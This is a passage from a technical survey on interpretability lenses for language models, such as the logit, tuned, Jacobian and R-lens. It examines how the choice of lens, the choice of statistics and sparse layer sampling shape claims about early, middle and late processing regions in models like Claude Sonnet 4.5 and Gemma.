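Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its token vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and when they removed the constant bₗ, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. The tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every prompt.

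A constant can greatly reduce a lens's KL divergence without adding any information about the prompt. Suppose a model's final output gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. A lens that always gives 0.99 and 0.01 has an average divergence of about 2.9 bits, while one that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 has an average of about 0.5 bits. Neither lens's output depends on the prompt. In early layers, a fall in KL divergence from the logit lens to the tuned lens may therefore mean only that the tuned lens has learned how often the model predicts each token. Since Belrose and colleagues start every map at the identity, a matrix that stays there may also mean that those layers contained little that was useful to translate.

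In higher layers, the matrix does use the input, which creates the opposite problem. Training rewards the use of any information that helps to predict the answer, including information the model has not yet used. If the state holds "planet" and "colour", the matrix can favour "red" before the model has determined which planet the question is about.

The J-lens is less prone to this because it uses a derivative, which measures only a concept's own effect, whereas a fitted map also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the concept. For example, if a final value is y = 0.5h + 2z, h is the number being decoded and z belongs to another position. If z tends to rise by 0.4 whenever h rises by 1, the best prediction of y from h has a slope of 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. The derivative of y with respect to h, with z held fixed, is only 0.5. The outside review makes the related point that a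 very small nudge is too weak to trigger the further nonlinear processing that would normally follow from thinking about a concept.

Skipping ahead affects which tokens top the tuned lens's list more than it affects the information in its scores. In Gurnee and colleagues' gallery of examples, words such as "Mars" and "nine" appeared in tuned lens readouts at some layers, but below the predicted output. *What do your logits know?* reports something similar for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers asked whether an object was in a picture and recorded the tuned lens scores of just two answer tokens at every layer. Probes trained on those scores could still recover much about the picture that the researchers hadn't asked about. A reader who looks only at the top tokens will miss this information.

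### The same prompt, different boundaries

One multi-hop prompt in the comparison has the answer "red", with "Mars" as the intermediate step. With layer depth scaled from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. The J-lens gives "color" at about the depth where its readouts first become coherent, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

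These readouts would lead to three different maps. With the tuned lens, the model seems to reach its answer at 38% of depth, and the later layers seem only to confirm it. With the J-lens, those later layers seem to carry out a sequence of reasoning steps. With the logit lens, meaningful processing seems to begin at about 58%. The model's computation was the same in all three cases, so published boundaries can differ by 20 percentage points because of the lens alone.

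*J-Space* (2026), a community article, shows a smaller shift in Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. Under the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replace it. A word for the animal therefore appears at least five layers earlier under the J-lens, or about 15% of the model's depth.

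The size of the shift depends on the prompt. On a mental arithmetic problem, the logit lens and J-lens both gave "nine" and then "seven", and the J-lens added only "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the J-lens gave a coherent series of words, but the logit lens output was mostly noise throughout, so a logit lens map of those prompts would have no middle region.

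How much the choice of lens matters also depends on the statistic. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results by depth. That check used one random seed and only a few layers. Still, the choice plausibly matters less when a lens only has to compare the scores of two known answers, which is much easier than picking one unspoken word out of the whole vocabulary.

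### What the J-lens selects

Two proposed mathematical accounts of what the averaging keeps could help determine whether the J-lens's readouts from early layers are noisy because of the layers or because of the lens.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the J-lens as an approximation to a fitted prediction. Their argument uses Stein's lemma, a result about the normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the state h is normally distributed and f is a smooth function of it, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear prediction:

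E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Whether a function's average derivative matches its best-fitting slope depends on how its input is distributed. For f(h) = h³ with h drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average derivative is E[3h²] = 3 and the best-fitting slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²] = 3. If h could only be 1 or −1, the average derivative would still be 3, but the best-fitting slope would be 1. On this account, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the average future final state, with one error because the network isn't linear and another because its states aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank toward the output, and Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

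This account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the J-lens works because it isn't a fitted prediction. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer states are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few enormous values. Yan and colleagues include a term for this, so the objection is to the quality of the approximation, not to the identity itself. But there is other evidence that the approximation fails where it matters. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built to read whole words and justified with the same lemma, sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The lemma in this form also ignores the future states' dependence on positions other than that of h, as in the example with z.

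Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of its effect under the lens into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the change that v causes in the final states. The second, ρ_τ, is near 1 if that change stays similar across token positions, and near 0 if it keeps reversing and cancels out. The third, ρ_c, measures the same consistency across contexts. Suppose one direction has an effect of 4 and consistency factors of 0.5 and 0.1, while another has an effect of 1 and factors of 0.9 and 0.8. The products are 0.2 and 0.72, so the lens favours the weaker but steadier direction. In four open models, directions favoured by the J-lens were more consistent across positions and contexts than random ones. Directions chosen for explaining the most variance were sometimes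 just as strong, but these factors ordered them much less neatly.

The J-lens averages over later positions, so it favours information that changes slowly across a document, such as its topic, over information that changes quickly, such as the type of word. When J-lens readouts in the middle layers are lasting and abstract, this is partly an effect of the lens. The preference alone can't explain why readouts become coherent at one depth rather than another, since the same averaging applies at every layer, but it could make a layer full of fast-changing grammatical information look empty. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of ω-J-lenses that favour effects repeating at a chosen rate across positions, and they demonstrate this selectivity on a toy task. Running several of these lenses on a real model would directly test whether an apparently empty layer is empty.

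### Newer variants

The R-lens changes how derivatives pass back through the network, because ordinary derivatives can misrepresent what a state contributes. For example, normalisation removes a vector's length, so making the vector slightly longer changes nothing, and the derivative in that direction is zero even though the vector determines the entire output. The R-lens treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, which restores the contribution. It applies a similar rule to the activation function in MLP blocks. Where a block multiplies two signals that both depend on the state, the R-lens halves the derivative, because a product such as h × h has a derivative of 2h, which would count the same contribution twice.

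These rules change only the backward pass, so the model's outputs stay the same. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a release of fitted lenses for eight open models, pairs each R-lens with a J-lens fitted to the same 25 prompts, so researchers can compare them directly. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four parallel streams, the R-lens also holds the mixing weights between streams fixed. The release reports the R-lens's measured advantage as cleaner readouts in early layers. If that holds generally, the layer where J-lens readouts become coherent partly reflects the J-lens's limits, and researchers shouldn't take it as the layer where meaningful content first exists. However, an R-lens matrix is no longer the true average derivative, so its directions need their own causal tests.

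Yan and colleagues keep the ordinary derivatives but average over fewer of them. They found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours, while others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Using only the strongest 10–20% of positions significantly improved the recovery of hidden words. They also tried to separate short-range prediction from concept readout by keeping or removing the same-position derivatives, but the two abilities improved or worsened together.

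All of these lenses list single tokens, so they handle ideas that take several tokens poorly. For example, a J-lens readout of a state about blackmail shows only "black" and "ext". The template lens handles whole words by averaging the states that come just before each word in specially written passages. It needs a fixed list of words (about 12,700 in the original) and a few hundred model runs per word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids the fixed list with the Concept Lens, which takes fragments such as "black" from a token-level lens, has the model complete them into candidates such as "black hole", and scores each candidate against the original state.

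In tests on 2,400 prompts and five open models, the Concept Lens ranked the hidden phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The main difficulty was finding candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the list, success rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and the lens. The separate scoring step matters because the model sees the original prompt while proposing candidates, so it could infer the phrase from the prompt instead of the state. These results support the view that the R-lens reads middle layers better than the J-lens. They don't test its early-layer advantage, because a hit counted only if it fell within a band of middle layers chosen beforehand.

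### Which lens for which question

Barez and colleagues distinguish the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how a state influences outputs and supplies directions for steering. The choice of lens for mapping layer regions therefore depends on what the regions are meant to represent. Running the logit lens alongside any other takes almost no extra compute and shows which boundaries appear under only one lens.

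| Question | Lens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model predict if later layers added nothing? | Logit lens | Noise in early layers, and in most layers of some models |
| How well can a linear map predict the final output from this layer? | Tuned lens | Shows answers before the model has worked them out; early gains may come from a constant |
| Which words does this state tend to make the model say, now or later? | J-lens | Noisy in early layers; favours steady, context-independent content |
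| Do early layers hold content that the J-lens misses? | R-lens, with a matched J-lens | No longer a true derivative, so needs separate causal tests |
| Does the state hold an idea that takes several tokens? | Template lens or Concept Lens | Fixed vocabulary and skipping ahead, or missed candidates |

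## Turning lens readouts into boundaries

Running a lens over a thousand documents produces a ranked list of words for every layer and token position. To turn these lists into a claim such as "the middle region starts at 38% of depth", researchers reduce the lists at each layer to one number, plot it against depth, and look for where the curve changes. However, a change in the lens can produce the same curve as a change in the model.

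### Four statistics

Agreement with the final token is the share of positions where the lens's top k tokens include the model's top prediction. It should stay low in layers that hold intermediate content and rise steeply in layers that select the output token. However, a lens can score above zero without using the model's activations. If the model's top prediction is a comma, a full stop or "the" at 12% of positions, a lens that lists those three tokens everywhere scores 12% with k = 3. The best fixed list of k tokens is therefore a fairer baseline than zero. Agreement also depends on the choice of lens, since the tuned lens predicts the final output better than the J-lens at every depth.

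Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand far above the rest. For the scores x in one readout, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution, which is roughly what many small, unrelated contributions add up to. If one token in 100 has a high score and the other 99 share a lower one, the excess kurtosis is about 95, regardless of the gap between the two scores. It should rise where readouts begin to concentrate on particular words. A few junk tokens that score highly on every input would also raise it, so it helps to subtract each token's average score first. A high value also doesn't distinguish middle layers from late ones. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's states into many feature directions and found high kurtosis both in features for abstract concepts and in features that promote the next token.

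Persistence is the log ratio of how often the same token tops the readout at two nearby positions to how often it does after the positions are shuffled. Suppose the top tokens at six positions are "music, music, music, war, war, war". Neighbours match in four of five pairs, or 80%. After shuffling, they match 40% of the time on average, so the log ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the two words alternated, no neighbours would match, but the shuffled rate would still be 40%. High persistence suggests content that extends beyond a single word, such as a topic.

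The shuffled baseline corrects for a lens that favours certain tokens everywhere, a bias that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes in the logit lens, because such tokens match equally often before and after shuffling. Shuffling within a document also removes content that lasts for the whole document from the measured persistence, while shuffling across documents lets a word that the text keeps repeating count as persistent content. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the J-lens's averaging favours content that changes slowly across positions, so some of the persistence measured with it comes from the lens itself.

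Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance across all the lens vectors in W_U·Jₗ. If four dimensions carry 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% of the variance, one dimension in four is enough to reach 90%. If each carries 25%, all four are needed. A low value means that the lens distinguishes tokens along only a few independent directions.

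Averaging Jacobians across contexts can by itself produce a low effective dimension. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one context, and (1, 0) and (0, −1) in another. Each matrix transmits both dimensions, but their average, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), transmits only one. In four open models, measured halfway through the layers, Ostrow and colleagues found that the average Jacobian's strengths in different directions can be far from those of the individual Jacobians. A low effective dimension in early layers may therefore mean that the layers' effects vary with context, rather than that they have few effects.

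### The map of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues start their map by comparing the lens vectors of different layers. At each sampled layer, they record how similar the J-lens vectors of every pair of tokens are, then use CKA to compare these similarity tables between layers. A high score means that the vectors for tokens such as "Mars", "Venus" and "seven" have much the same arrangement relative to one another in both layers.

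The layers fall into three blocks. The early one takes up about a third of the depth, the late one is short, and the middle one fills the rest. Gurnee and colleagues then reason from the two ends. The last layer's vectors must encode next-token predictions, and the first layer can hold little beyond the identity of the current token, so any workspace-like properties should lie in the middle block. This narrows down where a workspace could be, but doesn't show that there is one. The four statistics describe the blocks further:

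| Statistic | Early layers | Middle layers (about 38 to 92) | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final token | Near zero | Small step up, then a slow rise | Steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Rises from about a third of depth | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token | Near the shuffled baseline | Sharp rise to its highest values | Falls back toward the baseline |
| Effective dimension | Small | Sharp rise at the start | Second, smaller rise |

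Gurnee and colleagues call the three regions "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". These labels go beyond the measurements, and "early", "middle" and "late" would describe the same findings. The statistics for the early region are low values from one lens, which don't show that the layers do anything like sensing. The researchers also say that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors. "Motor" fits the data better, since the last layers' readouts match the next word. But the researchers concede that they have no principled definition of what separates a motor representation from a workspace one, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too.

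### Where the three lenses agree

A separate analysis compares the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses with one another. At each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between two lenses' vectors for the same token. On held-out text, they also measured how often the two top tokens matched and the symmetric KL divergence between the readouts, a version that gives the same value in either order. They divide the results into four ranges:

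| Depth | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Vectors nearly at right angles; readouts disagree | Vectors close to the logit lens's, but readouts disagree with both other lenses |
| 38–58 | Cosine climbs from near 0 to about 0.7; readouts still disagree | Tends to give the eventual output instead of intermediate words |
| 62–92 | Divergence falls steadily; top tokens begin to match | Readouts stay far from both other lenses |
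| Final layers | Vectors and readouts converge | Converges with both |

Between layers 38 and 58, the vectors of the J-lens and the logit lens become more similar, but their readouts still differ. This is possible because, even at a cosine of 0.7, about half of one vector's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) lies at right angles to the other, which is enough to change the top token. These are also the layers where Gurnee and colleagues most often see concepts in the J-lens readout that are missing from the logit lens readout.

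The four ranges match the map, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. The change at 38 is in the J-lens's vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the same low effective dimension that is already among the four statistics. The only pair that excludes the J-lens is the logit and tuned lenses, whose readouts differ until the last layers. The logit lens alone starts to show useful intermediate words at about 62, which would put the start of a readable middle region about 24 points higher.

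### One lens behind every curve

The four statistics all depend on the matrix Jₗ, so a change in all of them at the same depth is weaker evidence of a boundary than it would be if they were independent. If Jₗ compresses every early state into a few directions, it limits the possible readouts from those layers, which could lower the agreement, kurtosis and persistence along with the effective dimension. The changes in all four curves may therefore reflect a single change in the lens.

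A forum post about Google's Gemma-4-31B, *an exploration of the j lens*, shows how this could happen. The strongest early directions each slightly raised the probability of a very large number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the author's text sample. Readouts dominated by such directions would have low kurtosis and would rarely match the model's output.

The same post found three CKA blocks in Gemma, but only after the author included the learned scale from Gemma's final normalisation. This scale multiplies each entry of the vector and shrinks some entries about 30 times more than others. Without it, the CKA map looked completely different, though dropping eight entries from that calculation approximately restored the three blocks. The scale belongs in the calculation because it helps determine each token's score, as the formula in Gong and colleagues shows. The author concluded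 that the similarity among Gemma's early layers was spurious because it came from counting changes in the scores of tokens that the model would never produce. The author suspected the same of Claude's early block but had no way to check. The analysis was only about 30% finished by the author's estimate, so the conclusion about Gemma is tentative, but others can easily test the sensitivity to the learned scale.

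For the late boundary, only the depth and speed of the rise in agreement with the final token are informative. Agreement must be high at the top of any model, whatever its last layers do, because the J-lens turns into the logit lens near the output, and the logit lens gives the model's own output at the final layer.

The fall in persistence near the output could also come partly from the lens. Ostrow and colleagues note that the averaging selects less strongly among directions near the output, where the Jacobian is close to the identity. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a state's effect on its own position is especially prominent in later layers. The J-lens thus gradually shifts from summarizing effects on many future positions to reading the present one, so its top tokens would change more from position to position even if the model's states didn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted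 versions of the lens restricted to present or to future positions, and recomputing the persistence curve with each would show how much of the fall remains.

It is still unclear whether the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or the J-lens fails to detect what they hold. Gurnee and colleagues say that the CKA blocks can't settle this. The large approximation errors that Yan and colleagues measured in early layers favour the second explanation, as do results from the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens with modified derivatives. The post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the R-lens gives far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and sometimes shows concepts that the J-lens never does, especially concepts present only in those layers. Both lenses are applied to the same model computation, so the difference must come from the lens.

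However, *U-Space* (2026), which uses lens directions to detect when a model is uncertain, found that the R-lens brought no improvement in the early layers and that scores from the two lenses were strongly correlated across layers. The evidence suggests that the early region is partly a blind spot, but it doesn't show how much readable content is there. Gurnee and colleagues' best reply to the circularity objection is a test with ambiguous inputs. It doesn't need the J-lens, and it also shows a change near layer 38.

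### Sampling 25 layers

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, at 0, 4.2, 8.3 and so on up to 100. This makes 33 and 38 neighbouring samples, as are 58 and 62, and 92 and 96. The gaps between the ranges in the lens comparison therefore contain no sampled layers. According to the data, the middle region starts between 33 and 38 and ends between 92 and 96.

By this count, the early region has nine sampled layers, the middle has 14 and the late region has two. Two points are too few to tell a plateau from a slope, so the late "block" could be a steady change that continues up to the output. Measuring every layer above about 85 would show which it is.

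Sparse sampling also makes a boundary look sharper. Suppose a statistic is 0 at layer 32 of a 97-layer model and rises by 0.25 per layer to reach 1 at layer 36. Someone who measures every fourth layer, including layer 32, sees it jump from 0 to 1 between consecutive samples. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this exaggeration. In the models with more gradual transitions, they sometimes found smaller blocks inside the large ones.

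Any statistic based on the top token has a second source of sharpness, which remains even when every layer is measured. To rank first, a relevant token has to score higher than all of perhaps 100,000 irrelevant ones. Suppose the irrelevant scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A relevant token with a score of 3 almost never ranks first. With a score of 4, it does so about 4% of the time, and with a score of 5, about 97%. If the score rose by 0.25 per layer, the token could go from rarely ranking first to almost always ranking first within four layers, although nothing abrupt had happened in the model. Plotting the token's score or median rank beside the top-token statistic can show whether the underlying change is gradual.

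### Placing the boundary

The simplest method is to look at the curves and choose a layer. A researcher can weigh several statistics and ignore an obvious glitch, but another researcher may choose differently, and knowing which layers would suit their theory can influence the choice. Gurnee and colleagues describe their late boundary as an empirical judgement from several statistics and call it "somewhat post-hoc".

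A threshold is easier to reproduce. The researcher fixes a rule, such as the first layer where a statistic reaches half of its plateau, and applies it to every model. The result can depend heavily on the rule, as these invented persistence values show:

| Depth | 25 | 29 | 33 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

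With a plateau of 0.90, a 10% threshold puts the boundary at 38, a 50% threshold at 42, and a 90% threshold at 50. All three thresholds are defensible, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the curve, or report several.

A fitted breakpoint replaces the threshold with a model of the curve's shape. The simplest model has one constant level before the break and another after it, and fitting it means finding the split with the smallest squared error. For the values above, the best split falls between 38 and 42, with an error of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for a split between 33 and 38. A model with a flat stretch, a straight ramp and another flat stretch fits much better, with an error of about 0.003. Its ramp runs from about 32 to 47, which gives a range instead of a single layer.

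Fitting returns a breakpoint even when there isn't one. If eight values rise in a straight line, the two-level model splits them in the middle and explains 76% of their variance. Researchers should therefore check that a model with a break fits better than a straight line or a smooth curve, preferably on documents not used to fit the models.

With any method, it is better to report an interval than a single layer. One way to get an interval is to resample the documents many times, place the boundary again each time, and take the range that covers 95% of the results. The resampling should use whole documents because neighbouring positions in a text aren't independent. The interval should be at least as wide as the gap between sampled layers. It covers only the variation between documents, so boundaries from different lenses need separate intervals, and combining them would hide any disagreement.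 For example, counting only the uncertainty from the gap between sampled layers, readable content in Sonnet 4.5 starts between 33 and 38 under the J-lens and between about 58 and 62 under the logit lens.

The precision a study needs depends on how it uses the boundary. *U-Space* doesn't need to locate one because it fixes its readout layer in advance at two-thirds of depth (layer 40 of 60, 42 of 64 or 27 of 40). If the Sonnet 4.5 boundaries carried over to those models, that layer would be at least about 25 percentage points of depth from either boundary, so an error of four points would hardly matter. An experiment that removes "the workspace layers" has no such margin, so researchers should repeat it with the cut at each end of the interval.

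## Checking boundaries without a vocabulary readout

The statistics in the previous section all depend on one lens, so a fault in that lens could distort all of them. Researchers can also look for boundaries in the hidden states, or in how each layer changes them, without decoding any words. These measures can also mislead, but for different reasons, so a boundary that appears with both approaches is less likely to be an artefact.

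### Breakpoints in the tuned lens's corrections

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) place boundaries using the matrices of tuned lenses, without reading out the tokens the lenses predict. They trained lenses for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They write each lens's matrix as I + Aₗ, so that Aₗ contains only the lens's correction to the hidden state. A singular value decomposition splits Aₗ into directions ranked by how strongly the correction acts on them. The top k directions span a subspace, and they measured how far this subspace rotates from one layer to the next.

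Their measure is the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. For example, suppose that in three dimensions, one layer's subspace is the plane of the first two axes and the next layer's is the plane of the first and third axes. The planes share one direction (cosine 1) and are otherwise perpendicular (cosine 0), so their similarity is 0.5. The model's profile consists of the scores for all neighbouring pairs of layers.

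The profiles rise, level off and fall. Lombardo and colleagues assume that each has a single hump (unimodality) and divide each profile at two breakpoints. To check the assumption, they fitted two types of curve that must have one hump and two more flexible types, the Beta and Kumaraswamy distributions. Most fits explained at least 90% of the variance, the worst explained 75%, and the flexible curves did no better. However, the flexible curves can't have two humps either, so the comparison could not have revealed a second one.

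To place the breakpoints, the method smooths the profile and cuts it in the middle. In each half, it draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and chooses the layer where the curve is furthest from the line. The result depends somewhat on k, because a small k gives a noisy profile and a large one makes all the subspaces look alike. The method therefore repeats the procedure with k at 5%, 10% and 15% of the vector's length and takes the most common answer, or the median if all three differ.

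On average, the first phase takes up 19.8% of depth, the middle one 59.0% and the last 21.2%. When k ranged from 1% to 50%, the breakpoints had a standard deviation of at most 3.9%. The choice of k therefore matters little, although every setting used the same trained lenses. The phases varied more between models, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points for the first phase and 12.4 for the middle one.

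The procedure would also find three phases in a curve that has none. For the smooth arch y = 4x(1 − x), with x from 0 to 1, the line from the start to the peak is y = 2x. The gap between the arch and this line, 2x − 4x², is largest at x = 0.25. By symmetry, the other breakpoint is at x = 0.75. An arch with no plateau therefore gives phases of 25%, 50% and 25%, not far from the reported averages.

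How the phases change with model depth is better evidence. In the Qwen2.5 family, each additional layer adds about 0.89 of a layer to the middle phase, 0.11 to the first and nothing to the last. In OLMo2, the figures are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.11. If every profile were the same arch stretched to fit the model, each outer phase would gain 0.25. OLMo2's first phase grows at about that rate, but its last phase and both outer phases in Qwen2.5 grow much more slowly. This suggests that the outer phases, especially the last, need a roughly fixed number of layers, although each trend is based on only a few models.

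The method also depends partly on the vocabulary, because training a tuned lens uses the unembedding matrix. The similarity score ignores the size of Aₗ, so a correction close to zero counts as much as a large one. If the lens's matrix does almost nothing in these models' early layers, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top directions there could be mostly noise. They would then turn sharply from layer to layer and make the profile start low.

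Lombardo and colleagues also measured the states without any lens. The number of dimensions the states effectively occupy rises through the first phase, peaks near the first breakpoint, and then stays roughly level. In the last phase, the vectors that layers add to the stream grow up to ten times longer. These results support both breakpoints, but they are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and don't establish what each phase does.

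### The rank of each layer's transformation

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, look at what each layer does to its input. They ran 2,000 passages from Wikipedia through a model and collected the states before and after each layer in two large tables, Hᵢ and Hᵢ₊₁, with one row per token. After subtracting the average from each column, they found the matrix that best turns the first table into the second:

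Tᵢ = Hᵢ⁺ Hᵢ₊₁

where Hᵢ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares fit. Five of their six statistics describe the singular values of Tᵢ, which measure how strongly it transmits each direction. The sixth measures how much of the layer's output the matrix fails to explain.

The most informative statistic is the effective rank, which counts the singular values above some fraction of the largest. If the values are 10, 1 and 0.01, the effective rank is 2 with a cutoff of 1% of the largest and 3 with a cutoff of 0.01%. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the effective ranks were:

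| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 683 | 740 | 728 | 323 | 357 | 384 | 419 | 468 | 540 | 628 | 711 | 756 |

Fu and colleagues divide the layers into feature extraction, compression and specialization. In the table, the rank falls by more than half between layers 2 and 3, which supports a boundary there. The rank then climbs steadily to the last layer, so it doesn't clearly locate a second boundary. They also compare the states of different layers with CKA, which the previous section applied to lens vectors, and again find three blocks.

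The drop in effective rank persists when the cutoff changes, but its size varies. Lowering the cutoff from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ raised layer 3's effective rank from 64 to 507, while that of the first two layers stayed near 763. Effective rank also depends on the fitting method. In one comparison, it averaged 86.8 with ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix, and 43.9 with the pseudoinverse.

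A more serious problem is that the compression may occur only in the linear part of a layer's computation. Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting the states into a large set of random nonlinear features, and the ranks stayed high throughout. The linear matrix also fits later layers worse, and the unexplained part grows by a factor of about three and a half from the first layer to the last.

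The pattern isn't universal either. Llama-3.2-1B compressed more gradually than GPT-2, and a small distilled DeepSeek model compressed only mildly. RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of each position, kept a high rank at every layer. The role names in the GPT-2 results, such as "Syntax Analysis" for layers 3 and 4, come from earlier studies, not from the matrices.

A control experiment can show whether such patterns come from training or from the geometry of large vectors. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between layers and reports three phases in trained models, the first ending a quarter of the way through the layers. With random embeddings, the similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer and the phases disappeared. This is evidence that some of the structure is learned, but the paper uses the same fraction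 of depth for every model, so it remains unclear where the boundary falls in each.

### Compression caused by one token

A different kind of compression is the basis for the three phases that Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, call mixing, compression and refinement. They put the states of all the tokens in one prompt into a matrix X, with one row per token, and calculate its singular values σⱼ. Each direction's share of the total is pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ², and the matrix-based entropy is

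H(X) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy is low when a few directions account for nearly all of the total.

In the models studied, the vector at the first position, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, typically in layers 0 to 5. The entropy falls at the same layer. Many attention heads also begin to place much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. That token contributes almost nothing to the heads' output, so these heads are effectively switched off and less information moves between positions.

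This gives a mixing phase in roughly the first 20% of depth, compression from 20% to 85%, and refinement in the rest. The boundary between mixing and compression varies between models, and in some the mixing phase lasts only one layer. Within a model, however, the boundary barely changes with the input. In Pythia 410M it came at layer 5 whatever the input, and tests on code, prose and mathematics gave similar results across models.

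Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector must make the entropy low. Their bound is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with it. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. If they all have length 10, the entropy is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the first grows to length 1,000, it holds about 99% of the total, and the entropy falls to about 0.14 bits. The other 99 vectors haven't changed at all.

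The example shows why "compression" is a misleading name for the measurement. This entropy can fall even when the model hasn't condensed the meaning of the text into fewer dimensions. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to recompute the entropy without the first token.

In LLaMA3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token kept the entropy at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of letting it drop to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks persisted after the compression was gone. The intervention is stronger evidence than a curve alone because it identifies a mechanism behind the boundary, but it doesn't show that the layers after the boundary do a different job.

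Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's states. Accuracy generally peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, inside the compression phase. The later boundary is less distinct because the other tokens' vectors begin to lengthen at 40–60% of depth, long before the refinement phase starts at 85%.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports both boundaries. It finds that a few early blocks add the extreme values and a few late blocks cancel them by adding their opposite. But not every model has boundaries this clear. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), the largest values jump early and stay high in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but build up more smoothly in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) suggests that gated attention, which lets a model reduce an attention block's output directly,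 may remove the need for a separate compression phase. If so, this boundary reflects one way of limiting attention, and a model could work without it.

The three accounts also seem to contradict one another about the middle layers because they measure different things. Lombardo and colleagues pool states over many texts and find a high and stable rank. Fu and colleagues measure the transformation within a layer and find a low but recovering rank. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure the tokens of one prompt, including the very long first vector, and find something close to a single dimension. The three results therefore don't confirm a shared finding of low rank in the middle layers.

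### The same question in two languages

If early layers convert text into a form that doesn't depend on its language, the states for a question and its translation should become more alike. Shao, Wang and Fang tested this in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026). They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct logic and mathematics questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. At each layer k, they calculated gᵏ, the average cosine similarity between the last-position states for a question and its translation.

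The similarity between hidden states for the same question in different languages rose, stayed high through the middle layers and fell near the output. For different questions in the same language, it fell, stayed low and then rose. Shao and colleagues interpret these three phases as conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. The opposing curves are good evidence that the middle states depend more on content and less on language than those at either end. They don't show that the middle layers perform reasoning, because a model could store a question in a language-independent form without reasoning about it.

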